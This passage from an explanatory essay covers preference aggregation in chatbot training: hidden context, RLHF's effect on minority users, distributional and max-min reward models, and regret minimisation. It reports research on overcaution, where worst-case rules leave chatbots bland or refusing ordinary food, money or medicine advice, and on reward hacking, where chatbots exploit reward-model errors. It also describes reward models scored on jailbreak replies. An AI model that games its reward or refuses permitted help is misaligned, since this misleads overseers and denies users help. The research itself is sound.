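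A vote shows which reply someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions. Most of its users are well-off and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is slightly better for most users but much worse for the poor students, who need the information to see how they could afford college.

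The paper suggests that 80% of users might be well-off. The welfare scores below are invented to complete the example.

| Reply | Well-off students (80%) | Poor students (20%) | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the grant | 80 | 20 | 68 | 20 |
| Explains the grant | 79 | 50 | 73.2 | 50 |

Explaining the grant raises the average by 5.2 points, but leaving it out wins 80% of the comparisons. A rule that maximizes the average would therefore explain the grant, which helps the poor students. RLHF learns from the comparisons, so it would favor leaving the explanation out and serve these students worse than even the average-maximizing rule.

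The Borda count agrees with the average if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every reply. Otherwise the two can differ even when, in every pair of replies, the majority prefers the one with the higher average. The Borda count also depends on which replies the developer included. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025), raising a third reply's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, although nobody's preferences have changed. When they applied the same analysis to 1,519 opinion-survey questions, changing the mix of alternatives could alter the ranking for 306 and the top choice for 136.

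In general, no algorithm can recover the average from anonymous comparisons. If the grant information were worth 2 points to each poor student instead of 30, the same 20% would still choose it, but explaining the grant would lower the average by 0.4 points. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this limit for people who always pick the reply they like better. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to people who choose with some randomness but more consistently when their preferences are strong.

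Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can cost. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number $\beta$ measures how reliably people pick the reply they like better. If each person makes one comparison, then for every training method there is some population in which the best possible average utility is at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

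times what the method achieves. At $\beta=5$, the method gets about 39% of the best average. These are worst cases, and real populations may be much kinder. But some methods have better guarantees than others. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a chatbot that holds its own in comparisons against any alternative, comes close to this limit. RLHF's worst case is at least roughly twice as bad when $\beta$ is large, and it can grow exponentially with $\beta$ if the chatbot has to stay close to the original model.

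### Levels of welfare and gains

Suppose the developer knows the welfare scores and applies the infimum criterion. Explaining the grant wins because its lowest score is 50, compared with 20 for leaving it out. The developer might instead score each reply by how much it changes a student's welfare from the status quo, in which the chatbot doesn't mention grants. Explaining the grant then scores $-1$ for well-off students and $30$ for poor ones, so its lowest score is $-1$. Leaving it out scores 0 for both. The infimum criterion now selects leaving it out, which spares each student in the well-off majority a 1-point loss but denies each poor student a 30-point gain.

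If the chatbot already explained the grant, removing the explanation would score $1$ and $-30$, so the criterion would favor keeping the explanation. When applied to gains over the status quo, the infimum criterion rejects any change that makes any group even slightly worse off. It therefore protects the poor students only if the developer scores levels of welfare instead of gains, or if the chatbot was already helping them.

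Comparisons cannot supply those levels. If every reply were worth 60 points less to well-off students, they would still make the same choices. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards ranks replies the same way for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. This rules out maximising the lowest reward. A developer who does so anyway relies on an arbitrary zero point in each group's reward model, unless other information, such as the students' family incomes, fixes that point.

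Minimax regret needs no zero point. It compares replies within one group, so any constant added to that group's scores cancels out. In the example, the largest regret is 1 if the chatbot explains the grant and 30 if it leaves the grant out, so the chatbot explains it and the poor students get their information.

But comparing regret between users still requires a common unit, and the Bradley–Terry model measures the strength of a preference by its consistency. If someone picks one reply 95% of the time, the two replies' scores differ by $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$, whether the choice affects their education or is only a matter of taste. Suppose well-off students reject the grant information 95% of the time, while poor students choose it 90% of the time because some don't realise that they qualify. The difference for poor students is only $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, so minimax regret would also choose the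 reply without the grant information.

### Predicting a spread of utilities

The closest relative of the quantile-optimal rule in chatbot training is the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning. For each reply, the reward model predicts a range of utilities instead of a single number. One version assumes a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and predicts that $a$ beats $b$ with probability

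$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The other version, the categorical one, assigns probabilities to a fixed list of utility values. Either way, the developer can score a reply by a low quantile of its distribution instead of the mean.

The spread is visible in the pattern of wins. A reply that everyone finds mediocre beats nearly all bad replies and loses to nearly all good ones, while a reply that half the people love and half hate wins about half its comparisons against either kind. The model can detect this difference without data on who belongs to which half, whereas RISE needs $S$ in its training data.

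But the pattern requires comparisons with several different alternative replies. If we know only that 20% prefer the reply with the grant information, the model can fit this by attributing all the spread to that reply, which then has the lower 0.01 quantile. It can fit the data equally well by attributing all the spread to the other reply, which reverses the choice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had picked the more helpful reply in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The data given to the reward models did not indicate which instruction the annotators had followed. The researchers then gave each model pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often it scored the harmful reply higher.

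| Reward model | Comparisons used | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 0.01 quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
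| Categorical, 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best version cut the rate from 25.1% to 13.4% but lowered helpfulness accuracy from 68.2% to 66.2%. All of the improvement came from the quantile, since without it the categorical model did worse than the standard one. The loss in accuracy came from switching to the categorical model, and using the quantile did not lower accuracy further.

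The result is dated because the jailbreaks are from 2023, and the experiment tested reward models without using them to train a chatbot. The hidden variable was the labelling objective, not a trait of the user. Each objective accounted for half the comparisons, so neither resembled a rare group, and the dataset's creators knew which objective applied to each comparison. The experiment shows that using a low quantile can make a reward model avoid replies that are good by one standard and bad by another, but not that the method protects a minority of users from a reply that suits everyone else.

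Scoring replies by a low quantile of user ratings also penalises harmless disagreement. If half of users rate a joke 10 and the other half rate it 4, while everyone rates a plain reply 5, the joke has the higher average (7 against 5) but the lower low quantile (4 against 5). A chatbot that applied this rule to every message would become bland, even where nobody was at risk.

Later work uses the spread of preferences differently. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger, 2026) predicts distributions of preferences and uses them for risk-averse decisions, though its tests used simulated ridesharing, not chatbots. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) addresses a gap in the original method, distributional preference learning, which records how much people disagree about each reply but not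 whether the same people lose each time. The original method therefore cannot distinguish two consecutive replies that favour different groups, which may be fair overall, from two that hurt the same group, which are not fair.

The method learns a set of complete reward functions, each meant to represent one group's preferences throughout. It starts with many random candidates and puts the recorded comparisons in random order. It discards the candidates that get the first comparison wrong, then those that get the second wrong, and so on. If every remaining candidate gets a comparison wrong, they all stay. The survivor of each pass through the comparisons joins the next generation, which the program varies slightly before repeating the process. The method aims for a Pareto set, in which no function could satisfy another comparison without failing one it already satisfies.

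On the same jailbreak test, the average of these functions scored the harmful reply higher 17.6% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.1%. Their 10th percentile scored the harmful reply higher 15.0% of the time, with 65.7% accuracy on helpfulness. This approach does better than the distributional method when both use averages, but not better than the categorical version with its low quantile.

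### Looking for the groups behind the votes

A developer who knows each annotator's group can train directly for the group that fares worst. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) does this with a version of DPO, and acknowledges that the criterion may be too conservative and may lower average performance.

If nobody recorded the annotators' groups, the developer can try to infer them from the annotators' choices. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, then refits each model to the annotators assigned to it. It then trains the chatbot to maximise the lowest of the models' rewards.

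The first experiment trained a single reward model on the choices of two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equally large, the model predicted the second group's choices with 70.4% accuracy. When the first group was ten times larger, that accuracy fell to 42%, worse than guessing, because the model had learned the majority's preferences and applied them to everyone.

They then trained Tulu2-7B, a small language model, on preferences from annotators simulated by GPT-4. GPT-4 also judged the replies by each group's preferences. On three datasets, the max-min chatbot beat the original model in 54.5% to 60% of comparisons for both groups. Chatbots trained with a single reward model and a ten-to-one majority won 54% to 56% of comparisons by the majority's preferences and 45% to 46% by the minority's.

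However, the max-min chatbot appears to have learned from groups of equal size, so it is fairer to compare it with a single reward model trained on equal groups. In that comparison, its lead shrinks to 1 or 2 points for one group and 2 to 8 for the other, and the test used only 50 prompts. There was little sign that protecting the worse-off group hurt the other, perhaps because the two groups' wishes were compatible. In a smaller test with GPT-2, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a review can be both. By contrast, no available answer in the running example suits both healthy and ill users.

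Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, replace the all-or-nothing assignment with probabilities. If a share $\eta_k$ of people belong to type $k$, the probability that annotator $i$ is of that type is

$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\eta_k\prod_j P_k(\text{choice } j \text{ of annotator } i)}{\sum_\ell \eta_\ell\prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice } j \text{ of annotator } i)},$$

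where $P_k$ is the probability of that choice under type $k$'s preferences. Suppose 1% of people belong to a type that picks the cautious reply 80% of the time, while everyone else picks it 20% of the time. Each cautious choice multiplies the odds that an annotator belongs to the rare type by 4. Three in a row raise the probability to 39%, and four to 72%.

If each person makes only one comparison between two replies, no amount of data will reveal users' hidden types. For example, if half of users rate three replies 2, 0 and $-2$, and the rest rate them $-2$, 0 and 2, votes on every pair split evenly, as they would if all users were indifferent. But if each user picks a favourite from all three, the reply rated 0 gets 12% of the votes, compared with 33% if all users were indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues show that three-way choices identify the distribution of preferences, provided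 that rewards are a weighted sum of known features and the replies vary enough.

Linking comparisons made by the same annotator also helps. If every type labels each pair, a developer can recover even the average reward. Suppose one type prefers $a$ to $b$ by $\Delta_1$ and another by $\Delta_2$. The odds of both choosing $a$ rather than both choosing $b$ are $e^{\Delta_1}\times e^{\Delta_2}=e^{\Delta_1+\Delta_2}$, so the developer can estimate the sum from the cases where the two types agree.

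Shirali and colleagues tested a method that discards every comparison on which user types disagree. They used Llama-3-8B and three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. For a chatbot trained directly on the comparisons, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. They prove that with more than three types, any such direct training method must discard these disagreements to find the best average policy. A worst-case rule would need the discarded disagreements.

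The mix of user types may also change after training. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) adapts DPO to guard against such shifts. None of these methods has become the accepted answer, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) still lists combining diverse preferences as an unsolved problem in the field.

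### Regret and overcaution

Once they have inferred the types, Chidambaram and colleagues minimise the largest regret across them instead of maximising the lowest reward. The regret of type $k$ under a chatbot $\pi$ is

$$R_k(\pi)=E_{\pi_k^*}[r_k]-E_{\pi}[r_k],$$

the shortfall in that type's average reward $r_k$ compared with $\pi_k^*$, a chatbot trained for that type alone. A type that no chatbot can please much therefore does not dictate what everyone else gets.

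The best evidence that this matters in language-model training comes from a related problem, errors in the reward model. A chatbot that trains against a reward model for long enough learns to exploit its mistakes, so the chatbot's score keeps rising after the quality of its replies has started to fall. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares a method that maximises the worst-case score with one that minimises the worst-case regret, under the assumption that the scores of all the replies to a prompt may be wrong by a total of $\delta$.

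For example, suppose three replies have scores of 3, 2 and 0, and $\delta=2$. The score-based method splits its choices evenly between the first two replies, because an error could lower the score of whichever reply it favored. The regret-based method gives the first reply 75% of the time and the second 25%. An error that lowers the first reply's score matters less under this method, because the second reply's score is close to the first's. If the reward model has ranked the replies correctly, the regret-based method never does worse than the score-based one.

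They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and measured its improvement with a separate reward model that played no part in the training.

| Training method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |
| Standard (GRPO) | 1.27 |
| Standard (PPO) | 1.20 |
| Worst-case score | 0.79 |

Guarding against the worst score performed worse than taking no precautions. A simpler version of the regret method reached only 1.17, so the method's advantage also depends on how the developer implements it. No people judged the replies.

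The method guards against errors in the estimated average reward of the whole population, but it does not protect a hidden group. If the direct answer to a weight-loss question really has the higher average reward, nothing in the method stops the chatbot from giving it to ill users. Minimising regret across types would at least take those users into account, but it still selects the direct answer in the running example. A developer who uses regret to avoid overcaution has to accept such results.

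The jailbreak experiments provide little evidence about overcaution. Accuracy on helpfulness measures whether a reward model picks the better of two replies to a harmless question, not how often a chatbot trained with that model would refuse the question. A strict worst case over every possible user would be far more restrictive than the 0.01 quantile, since almost any advice about food, money or medicine could hurt somebody.

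### What feedback leaves out

All these methods learn from what people prefer when they read a reply, but a worst-case rule is supposed to protect them from harm afterwards. An ill user who experiences food restriction as progress may choose the crash diet every time. If healthy users make the same choice, the two groups have identical preferences, and no method can use comparisons to distinguish them. If ill users like the diet even more, maximising the lowest reward makes matters worse, as with the exploitable users in the simulated therapy experiment. Shirali and colleagues warn that a policy trained on preferences does not necessarily reflect people's underlying interests.

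Personalisation has the same weakness, although it can satisfy preferences much better than a single policy. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), the best fixed choice for everyone removed only 5% to 22% of the avoidable regret from choosing at random, while the best fixed choice for each user, picked in hindsight, removed 66% to 76%. But a chatbot that adapts to the preferences of the user with an eating disorder may learn to offer the crash diet sooner.

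Even when a rare group does have different preferences, it may barely change the overall feedback. Suppose healthy users choose the direct answer 90% of the time and ill users 10% of the time. If 1% of users are ill, the direct answer wins 89.2% of anonymous comparisons instead of 90%. A reward model would score the direct answer slightly lower, but no one could tell from that small drop that one user in a hundred was in danger. The effect is even smaller for groups that rarely give feedback.

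A method that does find small groups could also be manipulated. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count already gives people an incentive to misreport their preferences. Maximising the lowest reward would strengthen that incentive, because it gives full weight to an inferred group of any size. A few hundred accounts that consistently rejected all mention of a topic could be mistaken for a vulnerable minority and stop the chatbot from discussing it with anyone.

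Training on measured outcomes would be closer to the infimum-optimal rule. With data from a panel of the kind described earlier, a developer could fit a model of later health for each hidden group and use the lowest prediction as the reward. This reward would reflect levels of welfare and would count harm that users welcome. However, the chatbot could learn to exploit errors in the outcome models, as happens with reward models. RISE chooses between two actions that both occur in its data, but a chatbot can write replies unlike any the panel received. Training would push it towards replies whose predicted outcomes were too good for every group, and the model for the rarest group would be the easiest to exploit because it would have the least data.
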